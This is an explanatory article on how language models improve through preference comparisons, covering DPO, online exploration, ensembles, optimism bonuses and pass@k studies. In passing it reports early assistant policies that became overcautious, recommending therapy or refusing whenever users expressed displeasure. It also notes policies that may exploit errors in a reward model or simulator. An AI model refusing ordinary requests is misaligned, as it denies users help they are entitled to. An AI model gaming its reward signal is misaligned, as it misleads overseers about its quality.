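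Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, the student's gains increased with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. But preferring the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model made the student worse. Training on these pairs lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

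The difference between paired answers can also favor worse behavior. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model generally writes better answers than the smaller one, but it's easier to trick into answering harmful requests. After training on the Qwen pairs, the student's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the Qwen pairs probably caused only part of the decline.

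### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting items into two classes. A student classifier learns to prefer one teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's. One can picture each classifier as an arrow in a many-dimensional space. A classifier is more accurate when the angle between its arrow and the correct one is smaller.

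On average, training moves the student's arrow towards the better teacher's and away from the weaker teacher's. The better teacher's arrow is closer to the correct one, so the net push is in the right direction. The teachers' errors also push the student sideways, but in a space with many dimensions these errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's own, so they rarely make its existing mistakes worse.

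For example, suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student. But if all the errors are unrelated, the student can reach only about 80.2%. Training for twice as long as it takes to get there brings the student back to 80%, and training even longer takes it below 80%, because the teachers' errors build up.

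In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a more capable 8-billion-parameter model that reasons through maths problems. One dataset paired answers from a 7-billion-parameter model with worse ones from a 3-billion-parameter model, without checking whether any were correct. Training on this dataset worked about as well as training on correct and incorrect answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse when it was trained to imitate the 7-billion-parameter model's answers. A wider gap between the two models that wrote the paired answers had little further effect on maths but improved results on science and programming questions.

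A second experiment is harder to explain as learning a direction. Lee and colleagues made pairs from one model's answers and sorted them by whether the final answers were correct. The student started at about 71.1% on maths. Training it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones raised this to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one incorrect answer to another raised it to 71.9%. Even training it to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones improved the score. They conclude that much of the useful information lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. But DPO on these answers may help a little whichever answer is chosen, and the differences are small enough that this could account for much of the gain.

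### How good the chosen answers need to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen answers matters much more than the gap between chosen and rejected ones. They started each training run from the same Tülu model and used a reward model's scores to control the quality of the answer pairs. They measured the results mainly with AlpacaEval 2 and used no human raters.

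Improving the chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected answers stayed roughly constant, while widening that gap without changing the chosen answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen answers had a weaker effect, with little further benefit once those answers were about as good as the student's own. The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement, because better quality in the chosen answers added only 0.7 to 3.0 points on Pan and colleagues' tests of general knowledge and grade-school maths.

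Their experiments also show that pairs of mediocre answers can be useful. They ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt by quality. Training on pairs of the second-worst and worst answers raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8, more than half the gain from pairs of the best and worst answers, which raised it to 36.5. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, pairs of the two worst answers raised the score only to 15.2 and made the model noticeably worse at following precise instructions.

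Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the data. The proof assumes that training on one answer doesn't affect any others, which isn't true of language models. None of the training answers in the bold-section experiment had close to 81 sections, yet the model learned to write answers that did.

A second theorem gives the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws:

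π_DPO(y|x) ∝ ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

Here π_w is the distribution of chosen answers, π_l the distribution of rejected answers, and π_ref the starting model. If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, the result is exactly the distribution of chosen answers. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen answers limit how good the policy can become.

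With a smaller β, however, the same formula allows the policy to go far beyond them. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in all three distributions, and the chosen answers are on average 0.5 better than the rejected ones. The formula then raises the starting model's average quality by 0.5/β, which is 0.5 if β is 1 and 5 if β is 0.1. For a given β, the increase depends only on the gap, however poor the chosen answers are. But an increase of five standard deviations relies on the pattern continuing where the data contain almost no answers. The 81 bold sections are an example of what can happen there.

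When excellent answers are available, comparisons may add little to imitation. Pan and colleagues kept the best answers as the chosen ones and used the current policy's answers as the rejected ones. On UltraFeedback, this method scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for imitating the best answers. Comparisons are more valuable when no available answer is good enough to imitate.

### How small gains add up

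The third way to improve is to repeat the process. Suppose the quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the policy learns to write answers as good as those picked. The better of two answers is on average 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the mean. The process then repeats with two new answers to each prompt from the improved policy.

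The total gain depends on whether the policy's answers stay as varied as they were at the start. The better of two draws has √(1 − 1/π), or 0.83, times the spread of a single draw. If nothing restores the variety, the spread and the gain both fall to about 83% of their previous values each round.

| Round | Total gain if the spread is restored | Total gain if the spread shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
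| 2 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 1.99 |

If the spread is restored, the average answer after five rounds is as good as about the best 1 in 400 from the starting model. If the spread shrinks, it is as good as about the best 1 in 40. The rater only compared two answers at a time and never had to wait for a rare good one.

In the second case, five rounds of picking the better of two answers equals picking the best of 32 answers from the starting model. The policy becomes more reliable but doesn't learn to write anything new. To go further, the updated policy has to produce answers that differ in new ways. Rater mistakes also slow progress. If the rater picks the worse answer a quarter of the time, however far apart the two are in quality, the first round's gain halves to 0.28.

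### New candidates without new human labels

In online training, a reward model usually replaces the human rater after the first round. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether new candidates help without new human labels. Their offline and online versions started with the same human preference pairs and used the same loss function, IPO, a relative of DPO. The offline version trained the policy directly on those pairs. The online version used them to train a preference model, which then labelled new pairs from the current policy.

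The online version did better on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Its answers were generally better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were better too. A separate preference model judged the answers in place of people.

The online version had no additional human judgements, so the researchers looked for other explanations of the gap. Neither the greater variety of the online answers nor the quality of the offline answers fully explained it, and it persisted with larger policies and a different kind of loss function. Offline policies were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but they wrote worse answers. The offline version improved when its training answers resembled what the starting model would write. Comparing a model's own mediocre answers may therefore teach it more about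 writing than comparing somebody else's, though Geng and colleagues got large gains from answers written by other models.

Later work also favours new candidates. Lanchantin and colleagues found the large advantage for online DPO described earlier, again with software as the judge. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a small example in which online DPO does better because it uses new candidates. The policy has a single adjustable value between −4 and 4. Offline DPO settles between 0 and 2, while online DPO moves to 4, which gives a better policy than any value offline DPO can reach.

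Offline training is still attractive when sampling is expensive, as it is for AI agents that carry out long research tasks. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained such an agent with DPO on about 21,000 pairs. The starting model attempted each task several times, and the researchers paired its two best attempts with its two worst. Tang and colleagues found this kind of offline data, generated by the starting model itself, the most useful.

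New candidates can't correct a mistaken reward model. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, both versions' answers first improved and then got worse as the policy moved further from the starting model. Once they were getting worse, the policy was exploiting errors in the preference data or the preference model, and more candidates labeled by the same source would only have reinforced those errors.

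### New labels every week

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, probably because the training data contained few very good answers. So about once a week they asked crowdworkers to compare answers from their best policy so far, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies.

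A controlled experiment with a 52-billion-parameter model tested the benefit of repeated labelling. One version used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from early models. The other used the same number, split evenly between answers from early models, answers from updated policies, and answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the version trained on the mixture. This is some of the strongest evidence for repeated labelling, because people provided both the training labels and the final judgements. However, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the updated policies and how much from picking the best of several answers.

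The experiment also showed possible signs of diminishing returns. Bai and colleagues' final reward model predicted 74% of the crowdworkers' choices between early answers, but only 67% of their choices between answers from the updated policies. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so each label is less reliable. Training also made the policy's answers less varied, as in the example with the shrinking spread. To counter this, the team collected answers from several versions of the policy at once.

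Bai and colleagues' work on harmful requests shows how comparisons between bad answers can fail. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful of two answers at each turn. The reward model learned to score those answers lower. Some early policies became so cautious that they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers had hoped the model would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. But each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so after the first turn the data contained no examples of a thoughtful refusal. Simply refusing was the easiest way for the model to avoid the answers it had been trained against.

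## The case for choosing what raters see instead of leaving it to chance

What a model learns from a label depends on which pair of answers the rater saw, as Anthropic's harmlessness data showed. In most preference training, that pair is two random samples from the policy. Supporters of directed exploration want software to choose the pair instead, by searching many candidates, estimating which comparison the model would learn the most from, and sending only that one to the rater.

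### Pairs that waste a label

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative, and sampled 16 answers. Two of them were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Comparing these is useless, because a rater can only choose at random or by taste in wording. Another two were "positive" and "Neutral." These differ in substance, so a choice between them shows which reading people accept. Near-duplicates become more common during training, because the policy's answers become less varied.

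Labels are also wasted on pairs whose outcome the reward model can already predict. If one answer wins with probability p, a single label carries at most this many bits of information:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A label on two evenly matched answers gives 1 bit of information. If one answer wins 88% of the time, a label gives 0.53 bits. At 98%, it gives 0.14 bits, so about seven such labels give as much information as one label on an evenly matched pair.

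However, the formula also gives a full bit to the two versions of "Positive", because choosing between them is a coin toss. An unpredictable label isn't necessarily useful.

### Missing knowledge and divided raters

A reward model can predict a 50% chance of winning for two reasons. It may have no data on answers of that kind, even though raters would mostly agree if asked. Or it may have plenty of data showing that half of raters prefer a short explanation of why the sky is blue and half prefer a detailed one. The uncertainty is called epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge and aleatoric when it comes from disagreement among raters. Collecting more labels reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

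An ensemble of reward models can separate the two cases, which a single model with one score per answer can't do. The models in the ensemble all fit the existing labels but may give different predictions elsewhere. The expected information from a label is then H of their average prediction minus the average of H over their individual predictions.

| Situation | Members' predictions | Average | Variance | Expected information |
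|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are divided, and the data show it | All 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| The data don't settle the question | Half 10%, half 90% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| One answer is clearly better | All 98% | 98% | 0 | 0 bits |

Only the case in the middle row is worth a label. The distinction matters in practice because raters are often divided. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, built a simulated rater from a model trained on human comparisons. When it labeled the same pair twice, the two labels matched only 62% of the time on average, as expected from a population split about 74 to 26. A method that simply looked for pairs with a near-even predicted split would use many labels on pairs that people will never agree about.

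### How an ensemble picks the pair

The ensembles in this research are usually epistemic neural networks, which take an extra number, called the epistemic index, as input. Each value of the index gives a different reward function that is plausible given the labels so far.

Training 100 separate reward models with nine billion parameters each would take far too much computing power, so Asghari and colleagues use an ensemble of 100 members that share one language model and a main head. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, which small networks called heads convert into scores. The main head supplies the ordinary score, and each member adds two corrections to it, one from a small network with fixed random weights and one from a network trained until the member's predictions fit the labels.

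The fixed random part makes the members' scores differ from the start. The adjustable part learns to cancel these differences on answers like those raters have already compared, so the scores still differ on unfamiliar answers. Together, the extra heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

To choose a comparison, the software samples 16 candidates from the policy, which gives 120 possible pairs. For every pair, it uses the Bradley-Terry formula to compute 100 win probabilities, one from each ensemble member, and sends the rater the pair with the highest variance. The variance is low for near-duplicates, where every member predicts about 50%, and for lopsided pairs, where every member predicts nearly 100%. Once the label arrives, the software trains the main head and the ensemble on it. This lowers the variance of similar pairs, so the next labels go to other kinds of pairs.

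### Savings in the first experiments

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this rule, which they call infomax, against three others. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, generated 100 candidates per prompt, and each rule picked two for the simulated rater. The researchers trained only the reward model and left the language model unchanged. They judged the reward model by the quality of the answer it ranked highest among 100 new candidates.

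Passive exploration picked two candidates at random. Boltzmann exploration favoured candidates with high predicted rewards but did not account for uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling performed best. It draws one ensemble member at random and takes that member's top-scoring candidate, then draws further members until one has a different top scorer, so both answers have some chance of being the best available. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000.

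Infomax learned quickly at first and then fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suspect that it kept using labels on answers that earlier comparisons had already shown to be poor. An ensemble's predictions can vary widely on how bad an answer is, but reducing that variation doesn't help anyone find a good one.

A fixed language model also limits progress, because its candidates never get better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, removed this limit by updating the policy as the labels came in. Their method, SEA, chooses one answer by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the candidate for which the outcome of the comparison is most uncertain. On a summarisation task, with Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model as the rater, SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as passive online training. Selection accounts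 for only part of this saving, because SEA also trains the policy on artificial labels from the ensemble.

Liu and colleagues point out that the best rule for choosing pairs depends on who the raters are. A company that collects choices from its users has to show them two good answers, because they came for help. Paid annotators can read a bad answer if the comparison is informative. In the experiments, choosing two likely winners gave the best answers during training but improved the model most slowly. Choosing pairs purely for their uncertainty gave the worst answers but a better model. SEA's mixture of the two produced the best model.

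### Twenty thousand labels against two hundred thousand

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the largest claim so far for directed exploration. They started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained to imitate good answers but not yet trained on preferences. They compared four algorithms, using 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to creative writing, with one comparison per prompt.

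| Algorithm | Source of the candidates | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Two random draws | Reward model once, then the policy |
| Periodic | Policy refreshed every 25,600 labels | Two random draws | Both retrained from the start at each refresh |
| Online | Current policy | Two at random from 16 | Both adjusted after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Highest variance among 16 | Both adjusted after every 64 labels |

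Performance was measured as the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched the win rate that the offline algorithm reached with 200,000. At that point, the periodic algorithm would not yet have updated its policy.

Continuous updating brought a problem of its own. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the update rule, which they call an affirmative nudge. When the policy's answer Y competes with Y′, the strength of the update on Y is

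P(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε

where P comes from the reward model and ε is a small positive constant. The software uses each pair in both orders. Without the nudge, a pair with P = 0.7 gives updates of +0.2 for the better answer and −0.2 for the worse one. If ε were 0.05, they would be +0.25 and −0.15, so the policy would become slightly more likely, on balance, to write the kinds of answers it had just written. This may work because pushing down a poor answer moves its probability to other text, with no guarantee that the other text is any good. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

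The KL penalty is also unusual because it measures the policy's distance from a running average of its own recent parameters instead of from the starting model. The policy can therefore end up far from the starting model, provided it moves gradually.

These experiments used a simulator instead of human raters. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback scored both answers, and the software then drew a choice at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities. The researchers chose a simulator much larger than Gemma so that its preferences would be too complex for the smaller model to copy easily. But unlike human raters, the simulator follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. It also judged the final win rates, so if the policy learned to exploit the simulator's quirks, the test counted that as improvement.

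### What selection contributes by itself

The tenfold saving comes from the whole method, including the fresh candidates that online updating supplies, so the fair baseline for selection is the online algorithm with random pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot both curves and describe the gains from online learning and from exploration as enormous, but they don't quantify either. Their information-directed reward model also has a larger main head than the others, but this probably doesn't explain its advantage, since the larger head didn't help the other algorithms.

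The older experiments give cleaner estimates. SEA's twofold to fivefold saving is relative to passive training that was also online, though it includes the effect of the artificial labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues' tenfold saving comes without any policy updates, but it applies to a reward model choosing among 100 candidates, and to double Thompson sampling instead of infomax. Oddly, the 2026 system returned to infomax, the rule that lost in 2024. This may be because the system's policy keeps improving, so fewer of the 16 candidates are the poor answers on which infomax used to waste labels.

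Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million labels with their method would match one billion offline labels, a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each algorithm's win rate with the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to keep up grows as a power of the number used by the new method. Going from 20,000 against 200,000 to one million against one billion implies a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.5, one million labels would be worth about 70 million offline labels, and the saving would be seventyfold. The prediction also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts.

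### A bonus for unfamiliar answers

Selection can only choose among the candidates that the policy has written. Optimism, the other main technique, changes the policy so that it writes different ones. It treats answers as good when there is little evidence against them. The policy then either finds a better answer or receives a label that corrects the mistake.

Xie and colleagues apply this principle in XPO, short for exploratory preference optimization, the version of DPO with an exploration bonus. In each round, XPO compares one answer from the current policy with one from the starting model. It then minimises

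DPO loss + α · Σ log π(ỹ)

where the sum covers all the answers ỹ that the starting model has contributed so far, and α sets the strength of the bonus. The extra term is smaller when the policy gives those familiar answers less probability, so training moves probability towards something else, unless the labels favour the familiar answers strongly enough to prevent it.

The bonus is a form of optimism because of the reward implicit in DPO. At the optimum, β · log( π(ỹ) / π_ref(ỹ) ) equals the reward of ỹ minus V, where V is the highest average reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy could reach on the prompt. For a familiar answer with a given reward, a lower π(ỹ) therefore implies a higher V. The bonus favours a low π(ỹ), so it favours policies that are consistent with the labels but imply that much better answers exist.

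In the two-answer example, online DPO could take 134,000 rounds to show a rater answer A. With the bonus, a rater sees A in the second round. Comparing B with itself still leaves the DPO losses tied, but log π(B) is practically zero under the starting model and about −37.5 under the optimal policy. The bonus therefore breaks the tie in favor of the optimal policy, which writes A.

The example favours XPO because B has only one alternative. A language model has an astronomical number of alternatives to its usual answers, nearly all of them worthless. Xie and colleagues' guarantee accounts for this through coverability, which is the coverage coefficient of the best possible sampling distribution instead of the starting model. In the two-answer example it is at most 2, since a distribution that gives each answer half the probability covers both. Nobody knows how large it is for a real language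 model. The bonus also makes the optimisation problem harder to solve, probably more so as β gets smaller, which is where exploration should matter most.

The practical gains have been modest. In the three-round Llama experiment described earlier, XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.0 on grade-school maths, compared with 27.3 and 72.9 for plain DPO. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with different random seeds can change the chat scores by 3 or 4 points, which is more than the 2.1-point gain on AlpacaEval 2. When Liu and colleagues reran XPO, it did slightly better than passive online DPO at one billion parameters but worse at larger sizes. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater, XPO did better than passive training. SEA beat XPO in both settings.

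### The trouble with a weak comparison answer

XPO takes one answer in every pair from the starting model, so its comparisons become more lopsided as the policy improves. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify this as the reason the guarantees for XPO and similar algorithms require a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. In Xie and colleagues' bound, the factor is e to the power of four times the range, which is about 55 for a range of 1 and 485 million for a range of 5.

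Comparing answers with a much weaker one yields little information because the logistic curve, which converts reward differences into win rates, is nearly flat when the difference is large. Suppose the policy can write two answers with rewards of 5 and 6, and the starting model's answer has a reward of 0. The policy's answers beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so raters' choices hardly reveal which is better. Against an answer with a reward of 5, they would win 50% and 73% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 60 times as many labels with the weak comparison answer as with the strong one. The problem is worst for questions with a unique correct solution, where raters' preferences are nearly unanimous.

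Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, makes two changes. It bases its bonus on the predicted chance of winning, which can't exceed 1, instead of on the reward. It also takes the second answer from a frozen copy of the policy, which it periodically replaces with a newer one, so that the two answers stay closely matched. Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed then grows only polynomially with the reward range. Xie and colleagues had left open whether any practical algorithm could achieve this.

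Drawing both answers from the current policy can also fail because of a bonus. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows this with three answers worth 1, 0 and 0, each with a starting probability of one third. It considers VPO, an algorithm related to XPO that measures every reward relative to a fixed reference distribution, which here consists mostly of the good answer. If the first comparison happens to involve only the two bad answers, both remain uncertain relative to the good one, so the bonus favours them. VPO then draws and compares the two bad answers again, which reveals nothing about how they compare with the good one.

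With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays far from the optimum for ½ · exp(R_max/β) rounds, where R_max is the algorithm's upper bound on the reward. If R_max is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. An ordinary random draw from the starting model would have produced the good answer a third of the time, but the bonus made that answer rare.

Li and Yan construct another example against XPO's way of sampling. The starting model almost always writes a terrible answer, and two better answers both beat it so reliably that raters' choices can't show which of the two is better. The harm they prove is smaller here, a reward shortfall of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64. They propose comparing the current policy's answer with one from the previous round's policy, much as SE-POPO does. They prove that this avoids exponential delays, but their bound grows with the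 number of possible answers, so it is of little use for text.

A later experiment supports the objection to weak comparison answers, but not the concern about drawing both answers from the current policy. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested both arrangements on a Llama model, using their own bonus and a reward model as the rater. When both answers came from the current policy, the average reward after three rounds was 0.21. When one came from the previous policy and the other from the starting model, it was −2.63. The win rates were much closer, at 92.5% and 91.7%.

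### Bonuses that cancel out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, raise a more basic objection. In theory, an optimistic algorithm trains its reward model both to fit the labels and to maximize the highest achievable reward after the KL penalty. They prove that this second goal has no effect on the resulting policy. One way to see why is that raters' choices depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt can raise the highest achievable reward without limit while leaving the policy unchanged.

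With some other measures of distance in place of the usual KL divergence, the bonus does have an effect, but it pushes the policy back towards the starting model, which is the wrong direction. Moving away from the starting model incurs a penalty, so the easiest way to raise the achievable reward is to raise the scores of answers that the starting model already writes often.

This criticism doesn't apply to XPO as implemented. Its software uses a formula, with log π(ỹ) for answers from the starting model, that differs from the theoretical bonus, and Li and colleagues show that this formula is a valid special case of their own. Their general version allows many formulas, provided that the bonus pushes hardest towards answers that the starting model rarely gives.

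Their tests, with a reward model as the rater, show small gains on ordinary prompts. On a Llama model, the win rate against the starting model was 73.1% for DPO, 72.4% for XPO and 75.0% for the best of the new bonuses. The gains were larger with a set of maths problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts, for which an automatic checker supplied the labels. After training, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, averaged across three maths benchmarks, was 56.9% for DPO and 62.8% for the best bonus. This fits the theory, since a bonus for unfamiliar answers should help most when the familiar ones are wrong.

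Zhang and colleagues' method, DEPO, brings the two techniques closer together by giving a larger bonus to comparisons unlike those raters have already made. It describes each pair by the difference between the two answers' internal representations in the starting model, compressed to 512 numbers, and records which directions past pairs have covered. In the simplest case, where n earlier comparisons lie in exactly the same direction as a new one, the uncertainty is proportional to 1/√(1 + n), so it falls to half its initial value after three comparisons and a tenth after 99.

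Zhang and colleagues trained the same Llama model with four methods for three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs, and treated the program that passed more tests as the preferred one. POPO in the table is the core of Chen and colleagues' algorithm.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 score | Easy programs solved | Medium programs solved | Hard programs solved |
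|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

All three bonuses beat plain DPO here, but XPO and POPO beat it by less than one point on programs. Each research team also finds its own method best, and the rankings sometimes differ. XPO finished slightly below DPO on Li and colleagues' Llama test and slightly above it on this one. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the strength of the bonus, DEPO's win rate on general prompts fell from 92.8% to 89.6%, below the 91.2% that DPO reached without any bonus.

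Work by Asghari and colleagues also gives a reason to prefer selection with a separate reward model. They tried updating the policy directly from labels, as DPO and all these bonus methods do. Their best attempt improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with their online algorithm.

### The candidates are still random draws

In the DeepMind system, an ensemble chooses the pair, but the 16 candidates come from ordinary sampling. If good answers are rare, a group of 16 will usually contain none, and the ensemble will then select two inferior answers. The system also limits the range of candidates slightly, because it samples only from the five most probable tokens at each step. An answer that needs a less probable token can't appear until training moves that token into the top five.

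Selection can make sure that a rater sees a rare answer when it turns up among the candidates. If one of the 16 candidates is good, a random pair includes it one time in eight. A perfect selection rule would include it every time, so for a very rare answer, selection can multiply the rater's chances of seeing it by at most eight. With the 100 candidates that Dwaracherla and colleagues drew, the limit is 50. Any gain depends on the ensemble giving the answer uncertain scores. If every member confidently gives it a low score, selection will pass it over.

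Optimism and online updating go further, because they change which answers are likely in later rounds. XPO can move the policy away from answers that raters have seen many times. But it isn't given the good answers that nobody has seen, and the theorem about sampling still applies. In the worst case, the model has to generate enough answers to come across a good one. Dwaracherla and colleagues hope that a model will produce millions or billions of ideas, one of them ingenious, and that raters' choices will eventually pick it out. Directed exploration would reduce the number of choices needed, but the model would still have to produce the idea.

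## Does training produce answers the starting model could not?

The first two views differ on what a trained model can do. If training only reinforces answers that the model already samples, the starting model should match the trained one if it tries many times. If comparisons teach the model what makes an answer better, training should also produce answers that the starting model wouldn't find in any reasonable number of attempts. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

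### One attempt against many

For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average of this value over all problems. If training only moves probability towards answers that were already common, pass@1 rises, while pass@k for a large k stays the same or falls.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The starting model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%.

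| Attempts (k) | Starting model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 64 | 86% | 53% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Training nearly triples the success rate on a single attempt. But with seven or more attempts, the starting model does better, because it solves the second problem once in 50 attempts, compared with about once in 1,000 for the trained model.

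Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers to each problem, count the correct ones, c, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include a correct one. With one correct answer out of 256, the estimate is 25% for pass@64 and 100% for pass@256. At the largest k, a single correct answer therefore counts as a solved problem.

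Yue, Chen and colleagues opened the dispute in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. Training improved pass@1 across several algorithms, model families and tasks, but the starting models matched or beat the trained ones when allowed many attempts. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained models fell behind at 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR doesn't give a model new reasoning abilities.

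### Evidence for reweighting

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with GRPO and an automatic checker, then drew 256 answers to each problem in Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection. The last column shows a modified version of the training.

| Attempts (k) | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with protected prompts |
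|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% | 42.9% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

GRPO leads by 15 points with one attempt, but that lead is gone by 256 attempts, where it trails by 0.8 points. That gap is about as large as the variation between the three runs, so the table is better evidence that the advantage disappeared than that training did harm. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2%.

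Zhou argues that training can make correct answers rarer on prompts that the starting model solves only occasionally. For these prompts, many groups contain only wrong candidates, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups. Meanwhile, updates on easier prompts change the parameters that all prompts share, which can make a rare correct answer less likely before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

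To test this, Zhou had the starting model try each training prompt eight times. If all eight attempts failed, training on that prompt dropped the reward and kept only a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This change raised pass@256 to 73.0% (last column) and also improved pass@1.

Factual recall is a natural place to look for reweighting, since practice can't teach a model a date it has never read. Yang, Zang and colleagues (*Beyond Reasoning*, 2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions without writing out any reasoning. Another language model judged the answers, and the test questions covered different facts from the training questions. On Natural Questions, a standard benchmark, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%. One or two attempts after training succeeded about as often as 16 or 32 attempts before it, but the gap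 between the trained and starting models was much smaller when each had 256 attempts.

The improvement also depended on how often the starting model found the answer. Yang and colleagues took test questions that the model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token and, for each one, counted the correct answers in 128 random samples. Training fixed about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6% to 13% of those with none.

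Even so, the hardest training questions were the most useful. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full improvement. Training on an equal number of questions that the model usually got right produced 31%. Correct answers to the hard questions occasionally appeared during training, and the algorithm reinforced them. On SimpleQA, where the starting models answered only about 4% to 5% of questions correctly, training brought no meaningful improvement. Both results fit the view that a good answer has to appear by chance, though its probability can be well below 1 in 128 if training draws enough samples.

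Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports curves that cross, as in the two-problem example. Training raised a Qwen3-14B model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. But the test had only 30 maths problems, so the drop is a single problem, from 20 solved to 19. None of the ten problems the starting model had failed to solve became solvable, which is more informative but also rests on few problems. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but said a different recipe, with more steps and more varied tasks, might do better.

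### Problems that became solvable

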